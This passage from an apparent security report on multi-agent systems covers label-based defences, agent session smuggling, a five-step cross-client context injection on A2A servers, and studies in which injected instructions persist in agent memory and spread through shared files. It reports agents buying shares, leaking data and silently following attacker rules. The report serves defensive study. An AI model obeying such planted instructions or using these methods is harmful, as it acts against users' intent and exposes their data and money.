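4. Before code files the claim, it checks the label of each value. The company's policy lets an untrusted value fill in the amount but requires the account number to come from the payroll system.

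If the hotel's notes contain an instruction to pay another account, the planner never reads it. The quarantined model may follow it, but can't call the payment tool, and the policy rejects an account number from an untrusted source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as isolating control flow (which actions happen) from data flow (which values they use). FIDES keeps a confidentiality label and an integrity label for everything the planner has seen. It checks each tool call against those labels and the labels of the values in the call.

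This protects the choice of action much better than it protects the accuracy of the data. The hotel could still write €900 for a room that cost €412, and the company would have to catch the error by comparing the total with the card payment. In Wang and Mannby's experiments, models resisted hidden instructions but accepted false records, which suggests that this gap matters.

The guarantee also depends on what the designers treat as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* assumes, as the earlier systems do, that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy. A company can reasonably trust its own code for contacting the travel firm's agent, but a remote agent isn't a trusted tool, so its answers have to enter the system as untrusted, whatever labels the agent has put on them.

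Another drawback is that the planner can't change course in response to text it isn't allowed to read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes have good reason to follow external documentation, and that strict rules can stop them. If the travel firm's reply explains how to request a missing invoice, the planner can't follow those steps because it can't read them.

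Newer designs try to recover some of that flexibility. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent keep using tools after it reads untrusted material, but under tighter limits. The outer agent receives a labelled result and can't inspect it without taking on its label. For example, a sub-agent could read the firm's explanation and look up the missing invoice, but not change a bank account. *SPA* extends plan-first control to agents that persist across several queries. Lotfi and colleagues had identified a related weakness in existing separation methods, which reduce the risk of injection at a single step but not the risk of attacks that persist over many steps.

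### One label through a summary

Suppose the assistant's model summarises the claim for a manager. Code gives trusted inputs an integrity value of 1 and untrusted inputs a value of 0. The summary takes the lowest value among its inputs:

I(summary) = min(I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ)

| Text | Who wrote it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Request to file the claim | The employee | 1 |
| Travel rules | The company | 1 |
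| Booking notes | The hotel, through the travel firm | 0 |
| Summary of all three | The assistant's model | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 |

The manager can still read the summary, and code can file it as a description of the trip. But code can't take an account number from the summary, because that requires a value of 1.

The summary gets a 0 even if the model ignored the notes. Code can record which texts went into the model, but it can't reliably determine which of them affected a particular sentence in the output. The rule therefore labels the summary as if the notes had affected it. Otherwise, an account number from the notes could lose its origin in the summary, just as it does when the travel firm's agent rewrites the notes.

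Confidentiality works in the opposite direction, and the output takes the highest level among its inputs. A summary of a public price list and a private medical note is as confidential as the note. A text that combines many sources therefore tends to be hard to share and hard to act on.

More levels would make the integrity label more precise. The company could give its own data a 2, booking fields that the travel firm produces a 1, and free text whose author is unknown a 0. The login justifies the 1 for the firm's fields, but it doesn't justify raising the notes above 0.

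### When almost everything becomes untrusted

If an agent has a single label for its whole context, reading one untrusted invoice lowers the label for everything that follows. If the employee then types a genuine request to change her account, the system will refuse it because the invoice is still in the context. Researchers call this label creep. The Dual LLM design delays it by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, but the label spreads again whenever the planner needs to read a result.

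Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep among several agents. They generated random tasks, mostly of 20 tool calls, in which some calls depended on the results of others. Certain calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and every agent that received labelled material kept the label permanently. The researchers measured the loss of usefulness as

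loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a high-sensitivity label ÷ all tool calls

If 12 of the 20 calls ran under the label, the loss would be 60%. A real system might block many of those calls even when they were harmless.

Losses depended on how the agents were connected. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, a star layout, which routes messages through a central orchestrator, lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal layout in which agents communicate directly whenever one needs another's result. A hierarchy lost about 4 points more than the ideal and a ring about 3, while a mesh linking every pair of agents matched it. Layouts with a larger share of the possible links had lower losses, with a correlation of −0.96 across only nine layouts.

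Spreading the work over more agents also reduced the loss, but added links to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number from 10 to 190. Giving the sensitive tools only to particular agents was also effective. For the expense system, the equivalent would be to have one agent read all outside material and to keep that material away from the agent that handles payments.

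The simulation contained no language model and tracked sensitivity, not trust. Untrusted labels should spread similarly, since one untrusted input is enough to make the output's label untrusted. The percentages describe random tasks and don't predict the loss in a real company. The more general finding is that even the ideal layout could not prevent label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need controlled ways to relax a label.

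A narrow answer format is one way to do this for trust. The original Dual LLM design lets the planner receive restricted outputs from the quarantined model, such as a choice from a fixed list. If the quarantined model can return only yes or no to whether the booking includes breakfast, a malicious note can make the answer wrong but can't use it to pass along a new account number. The company can also ask the employee to confirm an exact value through a separate channel, and code may then treat that value as hers.

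*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a signature from a known source might justify looser rules, for instance for a software maintainer's signed documentation. This makes sense for text the signer wrote, but much less for a signed booking record that quotes a hotel. The paper also considers soft labels, which estimate how much information an output contains from each input. Soft labels would keep one minor source from making a long report untrusted, but they seem a poor basis for approving payments, because an attacker may only need to get a short account number into the output.

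### Eon's provenance extension

Eon added information about origin to its A2A replies, but for a different purpose. In the Agentic AI Foundation's article, Schifter calls missing provenance the biggest gap her team found in the protocol. Her example is an answer that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, which a second person can't check from the number alone.

The team wrote an A2A extension that sends a structured envelope, called DataContext, with the text answer. The envelope has fields for the query, the meaning of the terms, the data's lineage (where it came from and how the system transformed it), the answer's confidence and governance flags. A colleague who doubts the figure can see which query produced it and what counted as a successful task. This is stronger evidence than a list of citations because someone with access can rerun the query.

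The envelope can show where the 41,203 came from without showing whose instruction prompted the query. Eon's assistant also draws on support-desk records and call transcripts, which contain the words of people outside the company. If a sentence in a support ticket prompted the assistant to ask for a list of customers, the answer could still come with a perfect record of the query and its data. The colleague could confirm that the list was correct, but not that anyone at the company had asked for it.

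The two kinds of record can still work together. If the lineage shows that an answer drew on support tickets, the receiving agent's code could label the answer untrusted. When Eon runs both agents, it can rely on the envelope for this. If the travel firm sent a similar envelope, the expense assistant's company would have to treat it as the firm's own account of its data.

### Labelling and signing instructions between agents

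Several proposals from 2026 would pass a record of a message's origin from one agent to the next. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that the receiver's software attach a provenance label to a message's content, giving its verified source. The software would copy the label into the context, into memory and onto anything derived from the message, then check it before a protected operation. The label would link the text to the login, which ADK's conversion function did not do. The software would still attribute the hotel's notes to the travel firm unless the firm had labelled them separately.

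IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, defines a signed message envelope with a stated purpose and an expiry date. Agents would exchange the envelopes in end-to-end encrypted sessions, and an A2A extension would carry them. The signature would give the receiver lasting evidence of what the other party asserted, which a login doesn't provide. The travel firm could separate its request from quoted material by putting the request in one envelope and attaching the hotel's notes in another that the hotel had signed. The receiver could then verify who wrote each.

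Signing individual instructions works well if agents forward them unchanged, but agents usually reword them. If the employee writes "get my hotel bill" and her assistant turns this into a query with dates and a booking number, her signature covers only her own words. The assistant could forward both versions, perhaps within a signed delegation record, but someone or something would still have to judge whether the query follows from what she wrote.

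Every agent along the way must also preserve the distinction. The IETF's September 2026 draft, *Agent Control Delivery Evidence*, warns that even if a source records a distinction correctly, an intermediary can remove it before the final recipient sees it. If the hotel signs its notes and the travel firm's model summarises them, the expense assistant receives only the summary, without the hotel's signature.

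Experiments have covered parts of this problem. The NTNU prototype tested whether an insurer's agent would detect changes to a signed request, but not whether an honest agent had signed a sentence that someone else wrote. Ye and colleagues measured how models read role tags, and Gregory and colleagues simulated how labels spread. Neither study sent labelled instructions between different companies' agents.

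The expense assistant's company can still label each field of the booking record as it arrives, without waiting for a standard. Its code can treat the price and dates as the travel firm's statements, treat the notes as text by an unknown author, and refuse to take a payee from either. The two companies would need a shared format only if the assistant had to give part of the record more authority than the travel firm has, for example because the employee had signed a change to the booking.

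## Keeping one conversation's state out of another

Labels on a booking record protect the expense assistant while it reads that record. Most A2A work takes several messages, though, and the agents on both sides keep some of what they exchange. A peer that the assistant invited can misuse the conversation, and an uninvited client may be able to enter it. These failures need different defences, because an invited peer passes every check on who may take part.

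### What A2A keeps between messages

Once an A2A task has ended, the server refuses any further message on it, but the context identifier can still be used. If the expense assistant's first message has no context identifier, the travel firm's server can create one, which it must return in the response. The assistant can later send that identifier with the identifier of an open task to continue the task, or on its own to start a new task in the same conversation. The server must reject a message whose context identifier doesn't match the context of the task it names.

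The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets each server determine what it stores under the identifier. The server MAY use the identifier to keep a history or rebuild the model's context window, and it SHOULD use the shared context to give relevant answers. It MAY delete old contexts but is not required to, so it can keep every conversation forever. If the employee's March hotel bill and her April flight share an identifier, the travel firm's model may read the March messages while it works on the flight.

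The remote agent can also ask for more input. It moves the task to the input-required state, the client answers with the same task and context identifiers, and the work resumes. *A2ABreak* points out that the agent can repeat this without limit if the answers aren't enough. An honest travel agent needs these follow-up questions to find out which of two bookings the employee means. But they also let the remote agent choose what to ask, while the client's model writes the answers from a context window that may hold much more than the task requires.

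### Agent session smuggling

In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a technique it called agent session smuggling, in which an invited peer exploits such an exchange. Its two demonstrations used a financial assistant as the client agent and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent.

In one demonstration, the user asked the financial assistant for an investment portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with harmless-looking clarification questions. As it answered them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its configuration, the inputs its tools accept and the full session history. Its activity log had 17 entries between the original request and the finished briefing.

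In the other demonstration, the research assistant again received a request for news, but it sent back extra processing requirements before its answer. The financial assistant then carried out four actions that the user had not requested, resulting in an order to buy 10 shares. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool, either from public information or from the leak in the first demonstration.

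The user received the news summary in both cases. The researchers could see the extra steps because their developer's interface displays every internal action. They expect an ordinary chatbot to show only the final answer, in which case the user might first learn of the purchase from a brokerage statement.

The two demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but they give no success rate and don't compare models. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild, and it attributes the weakness to the trust between agents, not to a flaw in A2A. That seems right, since A2A lets a remote agent ask a question but doesn't oblige the client to answer it. Palo Alto Networks sells products meant to stop such attacks, so it has an interest in presenting them as dangerous. But Wang and Mannby's tests also make the mechanism plausible, because models in those tests readily believed the results of tasks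 that the models themselves had set.

A hostile peer is also harder to deal with than a hostile document, because a peer with its own model can read each answer and adapt its next question.

Checking identities, for example with a signed Agent Card, would not have prevented either demonstration, because the research assistant was the agent the client had chosen and was working on the task the client had given it. The client's developers can do more by limiting the data and tools available to its model while it deals with the peer. They could answer the research assistant's questions with a separate model call that sees only the news request and has no trading tool. That model could not reveal the portfolio or buy shares, but it also could not tailor the briefing to the user's holdings unless the developers allowed the research assistant to know them.

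### Entering another client's conversation

*A2ABreak* describes a weakness it calls cross-client context injection, in which a client can add to a conversation it is not part of. A2A ties each task to the authenticated client that created it, and the server must check that link before it shows or changes the task. But a context has no recorded creator, and no rule requires a check before a client adds to it.

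Suppose the travel firm also serves a second company, whose agent has learned the identifier of the expense assistant's conversation. The attack takes five steps:

1. The second company's agent logs in with its own valid credential.
2. It sends a message with the expense assistant's context identifier and no task identifier.
3. The server checks that the two identifiers agree. Since the message names no task, there is nothing to disagree with.
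4. The server creates a new task in the existing conversation. The task belongs to the second company.
5. The travel firm's model answers with the expense assistant's history in its context window, and the server returns the answer to the second company.

The intruder never accesses a task that belongs to someone else, so the rules that protect tasks don't stop it. It may learn where the employee travelled and what her company approved. Its message also stays in the history, and the travel firm's model will read it the next time the expense assistant writes. The intruder can return repeatedly and add more messages.

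The rules say a server MAY accept an identifier from a client, so a server that turns the second company away is also compliant. The travel firm can therefore close the gap in its own software without waiting for a new version of A2A. *A2ABreak* doesn't show how many servers already turn such clients away. The researchers tested their reasoning in Alloy, a language for finding counterexamples to a design. In their model, the attack was possible under A2A's existing protections but not once contexts had owners.

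A2A's Technical Steering Committee responded to the researchers' report of this finding, but the specification doesn't appear to have changed on this point since.

WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) describes a new feature in the Java library for A2A that lets developers authorise access to tasks user by user, which helps when one server has many customers. Checking access only to tasks would still let the second company open its own task in the expense assistant's conversation, so developers need to test access to the context too.

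MCP has had a similar problem in released code. OSV's *CVE-2026-52870*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns an experimental task feature in MCP's Python library. The default code looked up tasks by identifier and didn't record which session had created them, so any connected client could list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them. The flaw scored 7.6 out of 10 for severity and was fixed in version 1.27.2. The AI security company Mindgard reports that a proposal for MCP included a sentence requiring servers to check permission on every task request, but that the specification of 28 July 2026 omits it.

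### How far an unguessable identifier helps

The intruder needs a valid context identifier. If the server picks identifiers at random from a large enough range, nobody will find one by guessing. A version 4 UUID, a common format for identifiers, has 122 random bits, which gives about 5.3 × 10³⁶ possible values. Suppose a server has a million live conversations and an attacker tries a billion identifiers a second for a year, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ attempts. The chance of finding even one conversation is roughly

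(10⁶ × 3.2 × 10¹⁶) ÷ (5.3 × 10³⁶) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

However, the specification doesn't require context identifiers to be random. It also lets a server accept identifiers created by clients, which may prefer meaningful ones. Eon's identifiers, for example, include the user, so a colleague could work out part of one. Including the user would be a poor choice for a server with outside customers.

Even a random identifier protects a conversation only while it stays secret, but A2A uses context identifiers as labels, which both sides need and which appear in ordinary operations. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) shows an example request for a conversation's running tasks. The context identifier is part of the web address, so routine server logs will record it. He also advises developers to mark their traces, the records that follow a request through several systems, with task and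 context identifiers. This is sensible advice for finding faults, but it reveals the identifiers to everyone who can read the traces. No rule requires the identifiers to expire, so a contractor who once had access to a log could still have a working one a year later.

Companies can limit the damage from a leak by using each identifier in only one conversation. The brokers in MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* already do this, so an identifier leaked from the hotel's conversation with the travel firm would not give access to the travel firm's conversation with the expense assistant.

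Ghumare advises that having a task's identifier should not by itself grant access to the task. Developers have the same reason to apply that rule to contexts. Random identifiers are worth using because they take almost no effort to add and prevent guessing, but the server still needs to check who is using them.

### Contamination between users with no attacker

People who share an agent can also damage each other's results by accident. An agent that serves a whole office may keep one shared history, so an instruction that was right for one person can affect another's request.

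In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this happens. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for the user who introduced them but would cause an error for someone else. In a simulated Slack workspace, for example, one user and the agent agreed that the #general channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members. That was #general, but the agent posted the survey in #random, which halved its reach.

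The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly without it, and ran each pair three times. The workspace agent saw all users' full conversation history. A second agent, which writes code to query hospital records, had a persistent memory of earlier users' questions and solutions, which it reused. The table shows how often the earlier user's convention changed the later user's result, without and with a language model that removes personal conventions from text before the agent saves it.

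| Test | What the users shared | Results changed | Results changed with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack workspace | Conversation history | 57% | 6% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | Saved questions, notes and code | 71% | 33% |
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | Saved questions, notes and code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well on conversation because the convention was only in the text. In the hospital tests, the convention was also in the saved code. The cleaning step could delete the sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the function that rounded them, and the agent copied that function into its next solution.

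Many of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. In the eICU test without cleaning, the agent confidently gave a wrong answer in 98% of the failures and gave no answer in the other 2%. In the MIMIC-III test, 41% of the failures produced no answer, which at least tells the user that something went wrong.

The rates are high partly because the researchers designed every convention to conflict with a later task and chose tasks related to the convention. The figures therefore measure how often an agent goes wrong once such a conflict exists, not how often conflicts arise in an ordinary office. All the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

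Newer evidence suggests that labelling shared information by user isn't enough to prevent the problem. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested agents that could see several users' preferences. The researchers labelled each preference with its user, and designated the current user's preferences as authoritative and everyone else's as weak hints. Agents still applied other people's preferences, including one for business-class flights. Gemma had the highest rate of confirmed misuse in coding, while Gemini and DeepSeek had the highest rates in service tasks such as ordering. As with the role tags that Ye and colleagues studied, the models did not reliably act on the labels in their prompts.

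For the travel firm, this means two employees of the same company can affect each other's bookings without anyone breaking in. If the agent learns that one of them always wants a flexible fare, it may buy one for a colleague whose department doesn't allow them.

### Giving each conversation an owner

*A2ABreak* proposes to fix this by treating contexts as A2A already treats tasks. When a client opens a conversation, the server records the authenticated client as its owner. For every later message with the conversation's identifier, the server checks whether the caller is the owner or someone the owner has admitted, which ordinary code can do. If the caller is neither, the server must refuse the message without loading any of the history.

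When a server accepts identifiers made up by clients, its errors can reveal that another client's conversation exists. This happens if the server opens a new conversation for an unknown identifier but returns an error for one that belongs to another client. The server can avoid this by issuing all identifiers itself and, as with tasks, returning the same error for any identifier it didn't issue to the caller. Alternatively, it can store each history under the client's name and the identifier together. Another client that sends the expense assistant's identifier would then start an empty conversation.

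The harder decision is who counts as the owner. The login identifies the expense assistant, which may work for 500 employees. If the travel firm records only the assistant as the owner, the server will keep other companies out but will not separate the 500 employees from each other. To separate them, it has to store histories under three values:

(client agent, user, context identifier)

The user's name must come from evidence the server can verify, such as a token that names the employee, not from the message itself. A2A also has a tenant field for servers with many customers, but Ghumare describes it as an opaque string with no defined format. The server can use it to route a request but not to verify anything about the caller.

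Separate storage appears to work. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between simulated users to searches over a shared pool of entries. The researchers could block these leaks by dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each search result. In all three designs, software decides what enters the context window, so the model never has to ignore another user's data. Dividing the store is probably the safest choice for the travel firm, because in a shared store a developer who forgets the filter in one search exposes everyone's entries.

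Some conversations need several participants. The employee's manager may use a different assistant to continue a claim while she is on leave, and a rule that admits only the creator would stop him. The owner can authorise him explicitly. The authorisation should state when his access ends and whether he may read the history, add to it or both, because someone who can only read it can't plant an instruction for the next reader.

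Often the manager needs only one result, not the whole conversation. A2A has a field where a client can refer to related tasks, so the manager's assistant could open its own conversation and refer to the task that fetched the hotel bill. The server would have to check that the manager is allowed to see that task before loading it. He would get the bill without the employee's other messages, and his questions would stay out of her history.

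A shared history can be useful. If one employee discovers that a hotel sends its invoices only on request, her colleagues benefit when the agent remembers it. For this reason, Yang and colleagues don't want to end all sharing. They suggest recording where saved material came from and checking it again before another user's task relies on it. A company could start with separate histories and let a person move selected facts, such as the hotel's invoicing procedure, into a common store. One employee's reading of "last year" would stay in that employee's history.

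### Limits on turns

Ownership doesn't restrain a peer that belongs in the conversation, so the client needs to limit what that peer can do. The simplest limit is a maximum number of questions. For example, the expense assistant could answer three questions about a booking and refer any others to the employee. Its code should count questions across the whole conversation, because a per-task count would restart whenever the assistant opened a new task.

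A limit reduces how much a peer can extract by asking many questions, as the research assistant did in the longer of Unit 42's demonstrations. It offers much less protection against a single damaging request. The share purchase needed only four extra actions, and a limit low enough to prevent it would also interrupt honest work such as planning a complicated trip, which may well need more questions than a fraud.

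*A2ABreak* also found that paused tasks can wait indefinitely, which time limits would prevent. Closing idle tasks and deleting old contexts also gives an intruder less history to read. The travel firm should tell its clients when it deletes old contexts, as the specification recommends. Otherwise, an assistant that returns after a month may wrongly assume that the agent remembers the booking.

### Checking that the peer stays on the task

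Unit 42 also recommends a check that it calls context grounding. The client records the purpose of the user's request at the start, then compares each of the peer's instructions with it. If the peer moves too far from that purpose, the client flags the conversation as a possible hijacking and ends it. An instruction to buy shares, for example, should stand out as unrelated to the news request.

Clarification questions are much harder to judge. To choose relevant news, a research assistant could plausibly ask which companies the user has invested in. That question fits the topic, but the answer discloses the user's portfolio. An honest travel agent may ask which department will pay or whether a colleague shared the room, although the employee asked only for a bill. A check that compares topics may therefore miss the portfolio leak and block the travel agent's honest question.

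Unit 42 gives no figures for how many attacks the check catches or how many honest conversations it interrupts. The second figure matters a great deal because most conversations are presumably honest. In a hypothetical case, attackers hijack one conversation in 10,000, and the check catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real, and over 100,000 conversations, a client that ended every flagged one would stop 9 of the 10 attacks but abandon about 2,000 legitimate jobs.

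The harm from a false alarm depends on what the client does next. It could withhold only the suspicious answer and ask the employee, or continue the task without access to sensitive tools. Developers can also run the check only when the peer's message would lead to a disclosure or a tool call, so that it flags fewer honest messages.

Passing the check should not give the peer any new permission. If a language model makes the comparison, the peer's text can mislead it. The financial assistant's code can instead refuse every trade while it handles a request for news, however relevant the trade appears. The purchase would also have failed if the user had needed to confirm it through a separate channel. But users won't confirm every answer to a clarification question, so the client's developers have to decide beforehand which facts a peer may receive for each kind of task.

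## Controlling what agents remember and pass on to other agents

Separating conversations doesn't help once an agent has copied a sentence from one of them into its persistent memory. If the agent also puts the sentence into a shared document or a message, other agents may save it too.

### Four steps from one session to the next

An instruction reaches a later session in four steps:

1. The agent reads it. The hotel's notes enter the expense assistant's context window with the rest of the booking record.
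2. The agent writes it to memory. The assistant saves a note that reimbursements for this hotel go to a new account.
3. The agent retrieves it. A month later, the assistant's software loads the note into a new session, although the booking record is no longer there.
4. The agent acts on it. The model takes the note for a company rule and puts the new account in the claim.

Each step looks like normal work, because people want assistants to read records, remember useful details and apply them later. After the second step, the agent no longer needs the original text, so anyone who inspects the messages from the day of the bad claim will find nothing suspicious.

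Some agents load a whole file of notes at the start of every session. Others search a larger store and load only the entries closest in meaning to the current task. When agents search, a planted note can go unused for months, but a note about reimbursements will match almost every expense claim.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the second step as

M(j+1) = F(M(j), C(j))

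Here M(j) is the memory at the start of session j, C(j) is the record of that session, and F is the procedure that turns both into the memory for the next session. The record consists of prompts and responses, including material the agent read, and has no field for who wrote each passage. F therefore can't treat a sentence from the hotel differently from the same sentence typed by the employee, unless the wording shows who wrote it.

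The formula doesn't describe every system, because a developer can build a memory that records senders. But it is close to the default in OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that appears in several of the studies below. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), OpenClaw adds whatever its model selects to a text file without checking the content. The travel firm's verified identity gets into that file only if the model includes it, and the hotel's identity may never have reached the assistant.

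### How often a stored rule changes a later decision

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, tracked injected rules through all four steps in a publicly released benchmark. In one example, which closely resembles the expense case, an imported note contains an instruction to name a different company as the recipient of a reimbursement. The agent saves this instruction as a standing rule, and a later summary names the wrong recipient after the note is gone.

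The benchmark has 288 cases, which combine 24 attack templates with 12 settings such as email, finance and software repositories. The templates cover 12 attacker goals, grouped by who would be harmed: the user, the owner of the workspace or project, or someone outside it. In 192 cases the rule is in a file or other outside content, and in the other 96 it comes as an instruction from a collaborator with few privileges.

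Each case takes two sessions. In the first, the agent works with the material and the researchers check whether the complete rule has entered its memory. If it hasn't, they send the agent one follow-up message. Before the second session, the researchers remove the attacker's material and replace the business records. They then give the agent an ordinary task that doesn't mention the attacker's choice or ask it to recall the rule.

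The researchers ran every case three times on OpenClaw and on Claude Code, each with two models. The table covers the cases where the rule was in outside content.

| Agent and model | Sessions that left the rule in memory | Later decisions that followed a stored rule | Altered decisions as a share of all 576 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 480 of 576 (83.33%) | 360 of 480 (75.00%) | 62.5% |
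| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 of 576 (75.00%) | 330 of 432 (76.39%) | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 528 of 576 (91.67%) | 330 of 528 (62.50%) | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 of 576 (83.33%) | 285 of 480 (59.38%) | 49.5% |

The adoption rates of 59.38% to 76.39% apply only to attempts in which the rule reached memory. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, also includes attempts in which it did not. Claude Code with GPT-5 followed a smaller share of its stored rules than OpenClaw with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it stored more of them, so both ended with 330 altered decisions.

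The damage was usually hard to see. In 55.71% of the attempts with a stored rule, averaged over the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the legitimate task and showed no anomaly such as a loop or a contradiction. For attacks on the destination of a transaction, the average was 72.79%. A manager who checks only that the assistant filed a complete claim would miss most of these attacks. Comparing the account number with the payroll record would work much better.

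The collaborator's instructions are the closest the benchmark comes to a request from a peer agent. Agents stored them in 83% to 92% of attempts and then followed 75% to 90% of the stored rules. However, the test included no second agent or login, and the collaborator cases leave out every goal that harms an outsider, so they can't show that agents trust a collaborator more than a file.

The storage rates probably overstate the danger of ordinary reading, because in the first task the user explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention. In the finance example, the user tells the agent to reconcile an imported convention with its records and adopt the rules in it. The user is much more like an employee who tells her assistant to follow a supplier's billing guidelines she hasn't read than one who asks for the total of a bill. The request may also affect the second stage, since an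 agent has some reason to trust a rule that its user told it to adopt.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025, and GPT-5 also judged the results. In a smaller experiment, Claude Code ran on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, received no follow-up message, and carried only its memory into the second session. Agents saved the rule in 60% of 240 attempts when it was in text and in 52.5% when it was in an image on a web page. They made the attacker's choice in 42.5% of all attempts with text and 40% with the image, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. These figures cover one kind of goal, but they suggest that neither the follow-up message nor the use of older models fully explains the effect.

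### When the user doesn't ask for any rule

Two other studies from 2026 planted rules during unrelated tasks. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) gave OpenClaw and Claude Code quiz questions with an unrelated instruction in the material, while the user wanted only the answer. The instruction entered memory in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code, averaged over three models.

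In a later session, the user made a routine request, such as adding a calendar event. An agent that followed the stored rule also invited the attacker's account. Such leaks, through email, calendars, shared documents and forms, occurred in 55.5% of OpenClaw's later trials and 81.7% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's leak rate is higher than the rate at which it stored the rule, so the later trials seem to cover only agents that already had the rule in memory.

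OpenClaw saved the instruction much more often from plain text (99.4% of trials) than from PDFs (67.2%) or images (54.5%), and the order was the same for Claude Code. The researchers suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's task, while a PDF or an image passes through a tool whose output the agent is more likely to treat as untrusted. If so, a text message from an A2A peer could be riskier than an attached file, particularly where the receiving software labels the message "user".

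*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that used emails to plant false memories in personal agents. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved a false fact or preference, its reply gave the user no sign of this, and the false memory affected a later session. When agents checked the mailbox on a schedule, attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% for Claude Code's developer kit with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

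Simple handwritten emails never met all three conditions with these two models. The high rates came from emails written by a model that the researchers had trained for the task, so they reflect a capable attacker rather than an average one. The studies' tasks and models differ too much to rank their results, but together they show that an agent can save a stranger's rule without its user asking it to adopt one.

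### How an instruction spreads through shared files

An instruction stored in one agent's memory can spread to a second agent's memory if the first agent writes it into a file or message that the second one reads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested this using only files.

The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people in settings such as customer support, software engineering, healthcare and home life. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant with its own private memory. The assistants couldn't send each other messages and worked only when their users asked them to read, write or edit a file. Each simulation began with one poisoned file. An assistant that absorbed the attack from this file was at hop 1, and an assistant that absorbed it from a file written by a hop 1 assistant was at hop 2.

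The researchers also ran three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three poisoned files. In the table, the attack has reached an assistant if the assistant's memory contains the attacker's goal.

| Model | Assistants reached, small groups | Small-group runs that got to hop 4 | Assistants reached, groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
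| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

The paper's headline figure of 60% to 80% is for GPT-5.6 Luna, which resisted the attack best. The longest chains in the larger simulations had eight hops. The attack had more starting points and more time in those simulations than in the small groups, so the rise from 38% doesn't mean that size alone makes an office more vulnerable.

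The attack's spread depended more on how often assistants read poisoned files than on how well they resisted them. When an unaffected assistant read a poisoned file, it adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of reads by unaffected assistants involved a poisoned file. In one large simulation, a single document directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, through them, accounted for 22 of the 30 assistants that the attack reached.

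### The outside service

Agents normally summarise and reword what they remember, so a copied instruction tends to lose pieces each time agents pass it on. The main experiments avoided much of this loss by using a service that the attacker ran. An affected assistant kept an instruction in its memory to send each file it wrote to the service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack and returned the file. Between 96% and 100% of affected assistants sent at least one file, so the attacker also collected their users' documents.

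The researchers argue that the assistant still replicates the attack, because it writes the goal and the upload instruction into its draft before it contacts the service. That seems to describe the mechanism correctly, but the service repairs the copy at every hop, and the percentages in the table depend on that repair.

A version of the attack without the service spread less, reaching 21% of assistants in 30 simulated groups using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It reached hop 1 in 38% of runs, hop 2 in 30% and hop 3 in 12%. Most of the loss occurred because assistants left the instruction out of the files they wrote. Assistants with the attack in memory omitted it from 32% of their files at the first hop and from about 65% at the next two.

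The 21% counts only assistants that kept both the goal and enough of the instructions to spread it. By the same count, the attack with the service reached from 32% of assistants (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 73% (GPT-OSS-120B) across the four models. The gap between these results and the 21% is a poor estimate of how much blocking the service would achieve, because the two versions of the attack used different models and the researchers put less effort into developing the one without the service.

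Finding a working attack took more effort against stronger models. The researchers needed 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B, costing about $2 in calls to the model, and 4,002 runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, costing about $199. They stopped after 571 runs on Grok 4.6 without reaching their threshold. A determined attacker could afford to continue, but the study doesn't show that the attack works on the strongest models.

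### Spread through messages, and what a login would change

An instruction in a shared file can spread only after somebody asks an assistant to read the file. With direct messages, an affected agent can choose the recipient and start the exchange itself, so an instruction could spread faster and without any human action. Measuring how fast instructions spread by one route therefore doesn't establish how fast they spread by the other.

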